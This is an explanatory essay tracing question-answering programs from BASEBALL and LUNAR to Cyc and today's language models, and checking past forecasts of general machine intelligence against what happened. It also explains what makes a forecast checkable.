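# From question-answering systems to general adaptive intelligence: what was forecast and what happened

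## Question answering, adaptive learning and what a forecast claims

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, rather than a list of documents as a search engine does. Researchers have built such systems since at least 1961, when a program called BASEBALL answered questions about one year of Major League games. People have argued for about as long over where the work leads. Some expected programs that answered questions well to develop, within a decade or two, into machines that learn new tasks as people do. Others thought that answering questions had little to do with learning. Both sides made predictions, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

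### How a program answers a question

Imagine a small railway whose passengers can type questions about its timetable. A program answers them using a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules in a form a program can reason with. Two of the facts are that train 4 leaves Ashby at 9:10 and reaches Corley at 9:50, and that train 7 leaves Corley at 10:05 and reaches Dunmore at 11:00. One rule is that a passenger can change trains at a station if there are at least ten minutes between the arrival and the departure.

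A passenger types, "Can I get from Ashby to Dunmore before noon?" The program turns the sentence into a starting point, a destination and a latest arrival time, which it can compare with its facts. No train runs the whole way, so the inference engine, the part of the program that derives new facts from stored ones, has to work out the answer. It can use backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works backwards. Train 7 reaches Dunmore at 11:00, and to catch it the passenger must be at Corley by 9:55. Train 4 gets there at 9:50, so the answer is yes. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts instead, applies the rule to every pair of trains, and stores each connection it finds before anyone asks.

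Keeping the facts separate from the engine lets the railway's staff correct a departure time without changing the reasoning. It also lets the program print the chain of facts behind any answer, so that passengers can check it.

The timetable program is a closed-domain system, which means it deals with one fixed subject. The systems of the first decades were also closed-domain. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (2025), a comparison of question-answering methods, describes them as effective in their own domains but rigid and poor at adapting to varied questions. An open-domain system is meant to answer questions on any subject. The same paper dates work on open-domain systems from 1999, when TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of text-search systems, introduced open-domain question answering as a task.

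Writing out by hand the facts needed to answer questions on any subject would be an enormous job, so many open-domain systems search a large collection of documents instead. The program identifies the kind of answer needed (usually a date for "when" and a person for "who"), retrieves passages that share words with the question, picks out phrases of the right kind and ranks them. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They can often answer without looking anything up, using information stored in their weights during training.

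### The timetable program and the clerk

The railway also employs a clerk who answers the same questions at a window. The program is faster, but the two are otherwise hard to tell apart until the work changes.

Suppose the company buys a second railway. The program's builders enter its trains into the knowledge base and find that some of its halts are request stops, where a train stops only if a passenger signals, so they write a rule for that. Then they add a third railway, and eventually fifty. The program can now answer more timetable questions than any clerk, but the builders will still have to add the fifty-first railway themselves. The program also still can't help a passenger find a lost umbrella.

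When the clerk moves to the second railway, she finds a small bell printed beside some of the times and does not know what it means. She looks for a key, asks a colleague, mistakenly sends a passenger to a train that does not run on Tuesdays, and understands the timetable by the end of the week. A month later the company moves her to the parcels office, though she has never priced a parcel. She learns the new job without being rebuilt for it, by watching someone do it, trying it herself and improving after mistakes. Some of what she already knew, such as which trains run late and how to deal with an angry customer, helps her there.

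Adaptive general intelligence, which the clerk has and the program lacks, is the ability to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks from little experience, without being rebuilt for each. Formal definitions vary, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A narrow system does only the tasks its builders prepared it for. The timetable program is therefore narrow even with fifty railways, although that is very broad for a timetable program.

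One objection to this example is that the builders could automate the entry of timetables. If they wrote software that reads any printed timetable, the program could add facts about new railways without help. That would be a real gain, and it is roughly what an open-domain system does when someone adds documents to its collection. But the program would still acquire only the kind of facts its builders foresaw, for a task they chose, and it would be no closer to doing the work of the parcels office.

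The word "learning" can confuse here, because engineers also use it for part of the building process. *LiCQA* (2026), which presents a system for answering complex questions from a collection of documents, points out that many of the best-known modern systems need a large number of training samples. Each sample consists of a question, a passage that contains the answer, and the answer itself, and from these the system learns to pick answers out of passages. This is a kind of learning, but it covers one task, which people chose in advance, and it takes many examples, whereas the clerk learned to handle parcels on the job from a few.

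The railway example shows that a program can answer more and more questions without coming any nearer to the clerk's ability, but it does not rule out that a program built to answer questions could acquire that ability. A system trained on enough varied material might pick up general ways of learning as a by-product. The only way to find out is to build such systems and test them on unfamiliar work.

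### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast has to contain an event, a date and a probability if someone is to check it later, so nobody can score a prediction like "Machines will soon understand us."

The event must be described precisely enough that two people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it had happened. "A program will do the clerk's job" is too vague because it doesn't specify which of her duties count, how many mistakes are tolerable, or how much preparation the builders may do beforehand. The amount of preparation matters most, because a team with a year to spare could probably prepare a narrow system for the parcels office, and that system's success would be little evidence that it could learn.

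A prediction that something will happen can't be proved wrong if it has no date, because its author can always ask for more time. One counterexample can refute a prediction that something will never happen, but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

Forecasts include a probability because people interpret words like "likely" differently, and because giving an event a 60 percent chance is a different claim from calling it certain. For a quantity, forecasters often give a spread of values. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, forecast the time horizon of the best model at the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours,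 meaning she thought the result equally likely to fall above or below that. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she gave the result a one in five chance of falling below 15 and the same chance of exceeding 40.

This forecast has all the parts, but it was still awkward to score. Seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already judged her numbers much too low. But the 95 percent confidence interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR then added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, before its next update in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Cotra had made her forecast with the older, shorter tasks in view, so a horizon measured on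 the new set could not settle how good her median was, whether or not it was close to 24 hours. A forecast has to specify the test as well as the score, because tests become too easy as models improve.

"Median" is also used for groups, where the median forecast is the middle value when the forecasts are put in order. If five experts expect a machine that can replace the clerk in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and never, the median is 2045. Survey researchers prefer the median to the average because a "never" can't be averaged, and because the median would not move if the expert who said 2080 had said 2300. But the median hides disagreement, because five experts who all named years between 2044 and 2046 could also produce a median of 2045.

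Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them happen. When she forecasts quantities, about three in five results should fall between her 20th and 80th percentiles. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. Someone who gave an event a 10 percent chance, and then saw it happen, may have been badly wrong or may have seen the one case in ten. This makes forecasts of general intelligence hard to judge, because the event happens at most once, and it is one reason to look at how the same people did on smaller questions.

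A well-calibrated forecast can also be of little use. If three in ten trains run late, a forecaster who gives every train a 30 percent chance of being late is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell a passenger whether a particular train is more likely to be late than any other.

### Three separate questions

Predictions about question-answering systems tend to conflate how good the answers will be, whether the system will learn unfamiliar tasks, and when each will happen. Each claim needs to be judged separately, because a prediction can be right about one and wrong about another.

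Suppose the railway company in the earlier example asked three people in 1990 about the next twenty years. The engineer predicted that by 2010 the program would correctly answer 95 of every 100 passenger questions, and that the company could also move it to the parcels office and leave it to learn the work there. The stationmaster thought both ideas were absurd. A director, who had no view on train timetables, said only that a machine would be able to learn a clerk's job by 2010.

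In 2010 the program answers 97 questions in 100 correctly and can do nothing else. The engineer was right about the answers and wrong about the learning, and the opposite was true of the stationmaster. Suppose that in 2026 a machine goes to the parcels office and learns the work in a week. The director was then right that this could happen, but sixteen years too early. The stationmaster was right about 2010, but would have been wrong to conclude that it was impossible. Anyone who scored these people only as optimists or pessimists would miss most of what can be learned from their forecasts.

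Measuring question answering also needs care, because a system may decline to answer. If the program attempts 60 of 100 passengers' questions and gets 54 right, its precision, the share of attempted questions it answered correctly, is 90 percent, but only 54 of the 100 passengers got a correct answer. A forecaster who promised "90 percent accuracy" could be right or wrong, depending on which number was meant.

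### From 1957 to December 2026

These forecasts begin in 1957, four years before BASEBALL. Language models now take questions on nearly any subject, and their answers are very good. Some of what they produce was not in any earlier document. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge worked with the model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

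AI systems have also become better at learning new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing. In September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100 percent, according to Faisal, but only with software that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next. In the foundation's standard harness (the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools), the same model scored 70.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent.

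Some of this looks much like the clerk's first week. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which each agent tries a few moves, writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, and consults those notes later. The system does not train on the test games, so whatever it learns about them is in its notes and its current input. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

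Small games are very different from the full range of jobs a clerk might be given, and models still do worse on tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two examples from METR's November tests. Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The ARC Prize Foundation plans its next test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

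## The first question answerers and the first forecasts, 1957 to 1973

Researchers at the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built BASEBALL with money from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. They thought executives, military commanders and scientists would soon need to question computers in ordinary English. In *Baseball* (1961), Green, Wolf and colleagues called the program a first step towards that. Baseball suited a first attempt because the vocabulary was small and the data were simple: the month, day, place, teams and scores of every American League game in one year.

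### How BASEBALL answered a question

The program read a question from punched cards and looked up each word in a dictionary. An entry gave the word's part of speech and its meaning, usually as an attribute with a value. "Red Sox" meant Team = Red Sox, and "who" meant Team = ?, where the question mark stood for the thing to find. The dictionary gave no meaning for words like "the" and "did". "Boston" had two meanings, the city and the team, so its entry named a small routine that used the context to choose between them.

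The program then worked out the grammar. It moved from the end of the question to the beginning and put brackets around the phrases, like this:

`[How many games] did [the Yankees] play (in [July])?`

Once the phrases were marked, the program could pick out the subject and the object. For a question such as "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?", a routine attached to "beat" used these to label the unknown team as the winner and the Yankees as the loser.

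The program used all this to make a specification list, which held the content of the question without its wording. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list was Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The rest of the program used only this list. The program also printed the list so that a user could catch a misreading.

The program stored the games like an outline, with months at the top, places under each month and games under each place. The search routine followed every path down the outline and compared it with the specification list. A definite value on the list, such as "July", had to match. A question mark matched anything, and the routine recorded the value it found. The program could not write sentences, so it printed its findings as an outline too. It added YES or NO if the question called for one. If any other question had no match, it printed NO DATA.

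Some questions needed more than one search. Green and colleagues gave the example "On how many days in July did eight teams play?" Every game in the data has two teams, so no single game can match "eight teams". The program first had to find which teams played on each day, and then search those results.

| Step | Day | Month | Team | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the stored games | each | July | ? | The days in July, each with the teams that played |
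| Count the teams | | | | A number of teams for each day |
| Search that list | ? | July | number of = 8 | The days on which eight teams played |
| Count the days | | | | The answer |

Suppose July had only three days, on which eight, six and eight teams played. The second search would keep the first and third days, and the answer would be 2. The program handled "every" similarly, by comparing the teams it had found with a full list of teams. That let it take questions as complicated as "Did every team play at least once in each park in each month?"

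BASEBALL could, for example, work out which team was at home from the place and the two teams, using a routine its builders had written for that inference. It had no general way to draw a conclusion from two facts. Paris was therefore a little too harsh when he wrote in *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, a 1985 survey of question-answering programs, that BASEBALL had no means of inference and so found nothing that its data did not state exactly.

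### The gaps its authors expected to close

BASEBALL accepted only questions with a single clause. It could not handle "and", "or" or "not", comparisons such as "most" and "highest", or questions about sequences, such as whether the Red Sox ever won six games in a row.

Green and colleagues described these limits as temporary. They expected "no important difficulty" in adding "and", "not" and words like "most". They thought questions with several clauses would also be fairly straightforward if the user marked where each clause began and ended, but that the program would need to be much more sophisticated to find the boundaries itself.

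Green and colleagues were less hopeful about ambiguity. "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" could mean "Did the team win more than half of its July games?" or "Did more than half of its wins come in July?" They knew of five readings, and pointed out that choosing one depends on far more than the question itself. They thought the most powerful improvement would be to let the program ask the user what a question or an unknown word meant. The program would then have learned new words from its users, but only words they could define using words already in its dictionary.

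Green and colleagues also considered moving the program to another subject, such as voting records. They could keep the search routine, which would work on any data arranged as an outline, and the grammar routine, which depended only on parts of speech. Someone would have to write a new dictionary and new routines for whatever replaced "winning" and "home team". Green and colleagues admitted that they could not call the program general until they had tried this.

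They reported no test with outside users. They calculated, correctly, that the program could answer millions of meaningful questions, but that total gives little indication of how often it could answer a stranger's question.

### Fifteen programs and the problem of meaning

Four years later, Robert Simmons, who led a question-answering project called Synthex at the System Development Corporation in California, surveyed fifteen programs that were already running. They included conversation machines, programs that made statements about pictures, and programs that translated English into logic. Simmons concluded that programs answering from a database had moved beyond initial research into early development. He listed the hardest research questions for general-purpose language processing as measuring meaning, dealing with ambiguity, translating into formal languages and searching large tree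 structures. HOPL's *DEACON*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reproduces the survey's abstract.

So the field thought it had a workable method for narrow systems, and knew that it lacked one for general systems. Synthex, which answered questions from the text of a children's encyclopedia, shows why. It indexed every word in the text and scored sentences by how well their grammar matched the question's. In Paris's example, the question "What do worms eat?" best matched sentences like "Worms eat grass", but it also partly matched "Horses with worms eat grain". The program had no information about worms or horses to rule out the second sentence.

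At a conference in August 1965, after five years on Synthex, Simmons's group reported that synonym dictionaries and thesauruses had not solved the problem. According to the extracts in HOPL, they now thought a program needed "a knowledge of the world", such as that cows eat grass, that walls are vertical and that grass does not eat. They were building a dictionary to hold such facts. It had room for two or three hundred words, and they wanted up to fifty thousand.

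Gerard Salton, a specialist in text retrieval, objected in the discussion that such a system could not be extended. He said it would work for various kinds of fish and then fail on whales, just as BASEBALL had trouble if a new team appeared. Another participant replied that the new system was in principle infinitely extendable. Both could have been right, because even if the system could always be extended, people would have to do the extending.

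### QA1 and QA2: answers as proofs

BASEBALL's builders had written a separate routine for each kind of inference. Bertram Raphael had done much the same in SIR, which answered questions about sets, parts and positions. He found that new types of question kept interfering with old ones, so large parts of the program needed rewriting. At the Stanford Research Institute, Raphael and C. Cordell Green (not the Bert Green of BASEBALL) tried to separate the reasoning from the subject matter altogether. Their paper *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems* (1968) describes the two programs that resulted.

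QA1 stored general rules alongside particular facts and used backward chaining to connect them. A user could add a new subject in a few minutes by typing in its facts and rules, without programming. But QA1 could handle only two logical connectives, "and" and "implies", and it could not answer "How many hands does John have?" Green and Raphael abandoned QA1 instead of patching it, and built QA2 around a theorem prover, a program that mathematicians had designed for finding proofs.

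QA2 used a method called resolution, which the logician J. Alan Robinson had recently published. To prove a statement, the program assumes that the statement is false and looks for a contradiction. It writes each fact as a list of alternatives joined by "or", so "every boy is a person" becomes "x is not a boy, or x is a person". Then it repeatedly applies a single rule of inference, which concludes "A or B" from "p or A" and "not-p or B". This is valid because B must hold if p is true, and A must hold if p is false.

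Suppose a user has entered that John is a boy and that every boy is a person, and asks whether there is a person. QA2 proceeds as follows:

1. John is a boy (stored).
2. x is not a boy, or x is a person (stored).
3. x is not a person (the question, denied).
4. x is not a boy (from 2 and 3).

The last line contradicts the first if x is John. QA2 records what it substitutes for x, so the proof also supplies the answer, and QA2 prints YES WHEN X = JOHN.

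A question about John's hands shows how much a person had to tell QA2. Green and Raphael entered the facts that every human has two arms and that every arm has one hand, then asked whether John had hands. QA2 printed NO PROOF FOUND because it had no rule for multiplying the numbers when a thing has two of one part and each of those has one of another. After they typed in the rule, the program answered TIMES(2,1) but did not calculate the product, 2.

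This was an advance on BASEBALL, because the same reasoning program now worked for any subject that someone could describe in rules. QA2 could also combine facts about different subjects. But it did not search for missing rules itself, and users had to write everything in formal logic. Green and Raphael were still connecting it to another researcher's program that translated English sentences.

The larger problem was selecting the relevant facts. Green and Raphael discuss a puzzle in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas and climb it to reach them. A program with realistic knowledge would also store the facts that monkeys can scratch their heads, jump up and down and go to sleep. Trying every combination of facts would produce "an unmanageably large number" of useless conclusions. QA2 therefore started with the negation of the question and fetched only facts that could combine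 with it, or with something already derived from it.

Even with only a handful of facts, the number of statements QA2 generated grew quickly. By Green and Raphael's count, it generated 5 to find a person, 27 to count John's hands, and 92 to find a person who was not a boy. They argued that everyday reasoning needs many facts but only short chains of deduction, so theorem provers might become useful for answering questions before they were useful to mathematicians. That is plausible once someone has picked out the right facts, but picking them out did not scale. Klinger's 1975 survey, *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, reported that deductive systems quickly became impractical as the number of stored statements grew.

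### LUNAR and the geologists' questions

William Woods and colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR for NASA so that geologists could ask questions in English about a table of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Woods (1978) explained in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that a geologist should be able to ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without having to learn that the table listed aluminum as AL2O3 and the rocks as TYPEAS.

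LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words, and the table had 13,000 entries. A grammar program first worked out the structure of the sentence, and a set of rules then turned that structure into a small computer program, which LUNAR ran once and discarded. For the question "In which breccias is the average concentration of titanium greater than 6 percent?", the program had to go through the breccias (rocks made of broken fragments) one at a time, collect the titanium measurements for each, average them, and list the rock if the average was above 6 percent.

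Woods had designed the method for airline timetables, and he then applied it to another subject, which had not been done with BASEBALL. He chose the program's own grammar rules, a set of data that nobody had arranged with questions in mind, and showed that the method worked there too. He still had to prepare the method for each new subject.

Woods's team tried out an early version of LUNAR on geologists in January 1971, at the second conference on results from the Apollo rocks. The Houston meeting drew some 400 scientists, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Visitors could ask whatever they liked, with no instructions on phrasing. Woods reports that LUNAR understood and answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Another 12 percent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10 percent because the program could not analyze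 or interpret the sentence.

LUNAR answered roughly 87 of the 111 questions. Of the rest, about 13 were clerical failures and 11 were serious ones. Later writers often put LUNAR's success rate at 90 percent, which counts the clerical failures as successes because the team could easily correct them.

Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, called the record impressive but examined how the team had obtained it. The geologists spoke their questions to an assigned typist, which removed any problems with spelling, abbreviations and punctuation. The team also screened out questions with comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that its data did not cover. Many people had asked something before anyone could tell them what the database contained. The 78 percent is therefore a good measure of whether LUNAR could cope with geologists' phrasing, but not of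 how often it would have answered a geologist's question. Woods wrote that the system never had a full test in real use.

Still, hardly anyone else had tested a system. Most researchers printed a list of questions that their program had answered, and Tennant showed how little readers can learn from such a list. He gave twelve similar-looking requests to PLANES, a later system for aircraft records, and invited readers to guess which ones it had interpreted correctly. The system correctly interpreted "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970" but failed on "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May".

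The BASEBALL paper had predicted that handling subordinate clauses would take a much more sophisticated grammar. Ten years later LUNAR handled them without help from the user, and it did need such a grammar. The paper was too optimistic about the short words. LUNAR still could not handle comparatives at the 1971 demonstration, and in 1978 Woods needed more than eighty pages to explain how to interpret words like "every", "some" and "not" when they occur together.

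### The forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky

Most of the people who forecast general machine intelligence in these years were not building question answerers. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made his best-known predictions in a 1957 talk, and he and his colleague Allen Newell published them the next year. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

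None of this had clearly happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as important, but a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a sixty-year-old question in algebra, in 1996, twenty-nine years late. The other two forecasts are too vague to score precisely, although most psychological theories are still not programs.

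In the 1957 talk, Simon also made the broader claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of these early predictions to their sources and noted that this one gives no date.

Simon and Newell had written a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, and they expected such programs to improve quickly, though they did not extrapolate from any measured trend. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser cites, many early researchers were also optimistic because they believed that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, which people could then apply to everything else. Deep Blue was a fair test of this idea, and it played chess better than any person but could do nothing else.

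Simon also famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually cite this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant machines with fully human abilities, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, including some manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also capable of doing, so the context changes Simon's prediction about employment more than his prediction about machines. Machines could not do all the work that people could in either 1980 or 1985.

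I. J. Good, a British mathematician, was more careful about uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave a single date, 1978, and a cost of around 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. He argued that the hard part was building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. People could get from there to a human baby by spending many times more, and from an ordinary baby to a Newton by spending only a little extra. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good deserves credit for giving ranges and explaining his reasoning, but nobody knew how to build the lizard-level machine his argument started from.

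Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, published two predictions in the 1960s. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, which is too hedged to refute. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation, few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. As evidence, he listed things programs had begun to do, such as learning games, solving abstract mathematical problems and handling expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, the 1967 prediction had failed by the late 1990s.

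The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky should not count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Raphael, who had spent time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were invented or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who put the wait at anywhere from four to four hundred years. However, Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky's view in 1970 is uncertain.

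These forecasters were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. Open Philanthropy (2016), which published Muehlhauser's review, notes that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no view on the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists for a paper published in 1973, only about a quarter expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years.

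Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put his doubts on record in 1961. He said that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a function that anyone could easily describe. Shannon did not know how to design such a computer, but his description fits the neural networks behind today's language models fairly well.

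### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation, published an objection to it in 1960 that also applied to question answering. He imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box, finds it, and the narrator says, "The box was in the pen." An English reader sees at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would fit in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammars do not contain that information, and the story's earlier sentences do not supply it. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning.

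Bar-Hillel anticipated the reply that programmers could supply the missing knowledge. They would have to give the machine a universal encyclopedia, which he thought absurd because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

QA2 partly answered Bar-Hillel's point that the number of facts is infinite, because a program that can deduce "more than five" from "eight" does not have to store both. But someone still had to enter the facts it reasoned from, and Simmons's group, which tried to do this, had room for only a few hundred words. BASEBALL avoided the difficulty by covering a single subject, in which "Boston" could mean only two things. On translation, the evidence soon favored Bar-Hillel. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific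 text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so, and the government canceled its funding for machine translation.

Bar-Hillel correctly identified the knowledge that programs lacked, but he was wrong that nobody could supply it. The Cyc project set out in 1984 to write the encyclopedia by hand. Today's language models easily interpret "pen" in his example as a playpen because they acquired the relevant knowledge from enormous amounts of text, a method Bar-Hillel did not consider.

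### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecasts more directly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described how quick success on simple cases in game playing, translation and problem solving was followed by much slower progress than anyone had expected. Researchers treated the early success as progress towards intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to saying that a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. He thought that people rely on abilities that rules do not capture, such as tolerating ambiguity and seeing what is essential in a situation without checking every detail.

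AI researchers mostly ignored the report or ridiculed it. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, answered with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to an MIT program. Some researchers treated the loss as a refutation, but a stronger chess program was one more early success, and the dispute was over what early successes prove. Open Philanthropy's review concludes that his criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that his opponents often misrepresented them. It adds that Dreyfus sometimes wrote as if no digital computer could do a particular task, when his argument was only about computers programmed in the style of the time.

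The question-answering programs fit his pattern well. BASEBALL seemed to need only a few extensions, but ten years of good work produced LUNAR, which was far better at English and just as confined to its database. Klinger, working in computer science, reached a similar view in 1975, writing that success in artificial domains implied little about real language.

But the argument cannot support a forecast of its own. Early progress is weak evidence about how much work remains, whether one thinks that is a little or a great deal. People also made small, unimpressive flying machines before they made useful ones. Someone who accepted everything Dreyfus wrote in 1965 should have been less confident in Simon's forecast of twenty years, without having any particular reason to expect forty or two hundred.

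### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published an assessment of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill thought the field's disappointments had a common cause, which he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million ways to take six steps and a trillion ways to take twelve. A method that works on a small store of facts can therefore become useless on a large one, however fast the computer. Lighthill praised one language program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, but it could only discuss and move toy blocks on a simulated table.

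Researchers could fairly reply that they already knew about the problem. Green and Raphael had described it in 1968, and much of QA2's design was meant to control it by choosing which facts to try. In a published review, McCarthy complained that Lighthill had divided the field into automation, the study of the brain, and robots meant to bridge the two, which left no place for studying problem solving in its own right.

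Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion but had not stopped it, and QA2's growing counts of statements suggest that Lighthill was right about the theorem provers. His argument was weaker as a forecast, because it holds only for programs that search through combinations of facts without good guidance on where to look. Better guidance can shrink the search enormously, and Lighthill's arithmetic did not rule out finding it.

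Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that the British government used the report to end support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for the field fell at about the same time. Historians disagree about how bad the decade was, and one of them dates a boom from 1975. They agree more closely that by the mid-1970s most researchers had stopped predicting general intelligence within a couple of decades, and that many had turned to programs that could do one expert's job.

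## Cyc and the plan to enter common sense by hand, 1984 to 2025

An expert system was a program that did one specialist's job, such as a doctor's or a loan officer's. Engineers built it by interviewing a specialist and writing down what that person knew as if-then rules. These systems often worked well within their subject and failed absurdly just outside it. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* recounts a famous case in which a car-loan system approved an eighteen-year-old who claimed twenty years of job experience. Its builders had not written a rule to check for that discrepancy, and the program had no general facts about ages and jobs that it could use to detect it.

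The builders could have added a rule comparing age with experience, but the next bad application would have contained a different error. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives other examples. A company's records can show employees who were hired before they were born, are their own emergency contacts, or charged dinners in several cities on the same night. A person notices all of these without a separate rule for each.

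Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had by then spent a decade trying to fix this problem. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called programs' tendency to fail on problems their builders did not foresee brittleness. They planned a single knowledge base of common sense that any expert system could fall back on. This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called absurd. Work on the project, Cyc, began in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

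### Learning at the edge of what one knows

Lenat had first tried to build programs that learned by themselves. AM, his 1976 thesis program, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, then ran out of worthwhile things to try. Lenat thought it had exhausted its rules of thumb, so he designed its successor, Eurisko, to invent new rules as well. Eurisko helped him win a war-game tournament two years running with fleets that experienced players jeered at, but it too eventually stopped finding anything worthwhile. Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck like this because they can draw comparisons from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge.

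Lenat's general principle was that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows." He illustrated it with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." "They" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. As with Bar-Hillel's toy box, a reader can settle the meaning only with knowledge of the world. A program that is supposed to get this knowledge by reading therefore needs it before it can read.

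Lenat's solution was to have people write the first part of the knowledge by hand. He thought that about a million axioms (statements that a program accepts without proof) would cover enough common sense to get learning started. He expected the program to collect further knowledge from the mid-1990s, by reading and by other kinds of machine learning.

This forecast includes a date and a quantity, though Lenat did not specify how much the program would have to learn for itself before the prediction counted as true. *DOUG LENAT*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", quotes him as seeing a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically affecting how the world works. That is a different event from a program learning to read, but the odds he gave make it unfair to call him overconfident for starting, though his later forecasts were bolder.

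### How Cyc worked

At first, Cyc stored knowledge as an entry for each thing, with a slot for each of its properties. This format was awkward for facts that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about what people believe. By the end of the 1980s Lenat's team had moved to an extended form of predicate calculus, a logical notation with variables and phrases such as "for every" and "there is". In this notation, "People love their children" becomes "For any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y." The extensions let staff write statements about beliefs and about other statements.

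To decide what to enter, the staff looked through random pieces of text for knowledge that the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head is the horse's, and that if "roof" replaced "head", the roof would be the barn's. From this the staff wrote down that horses have heads and barns do not, then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "Animals have heads."

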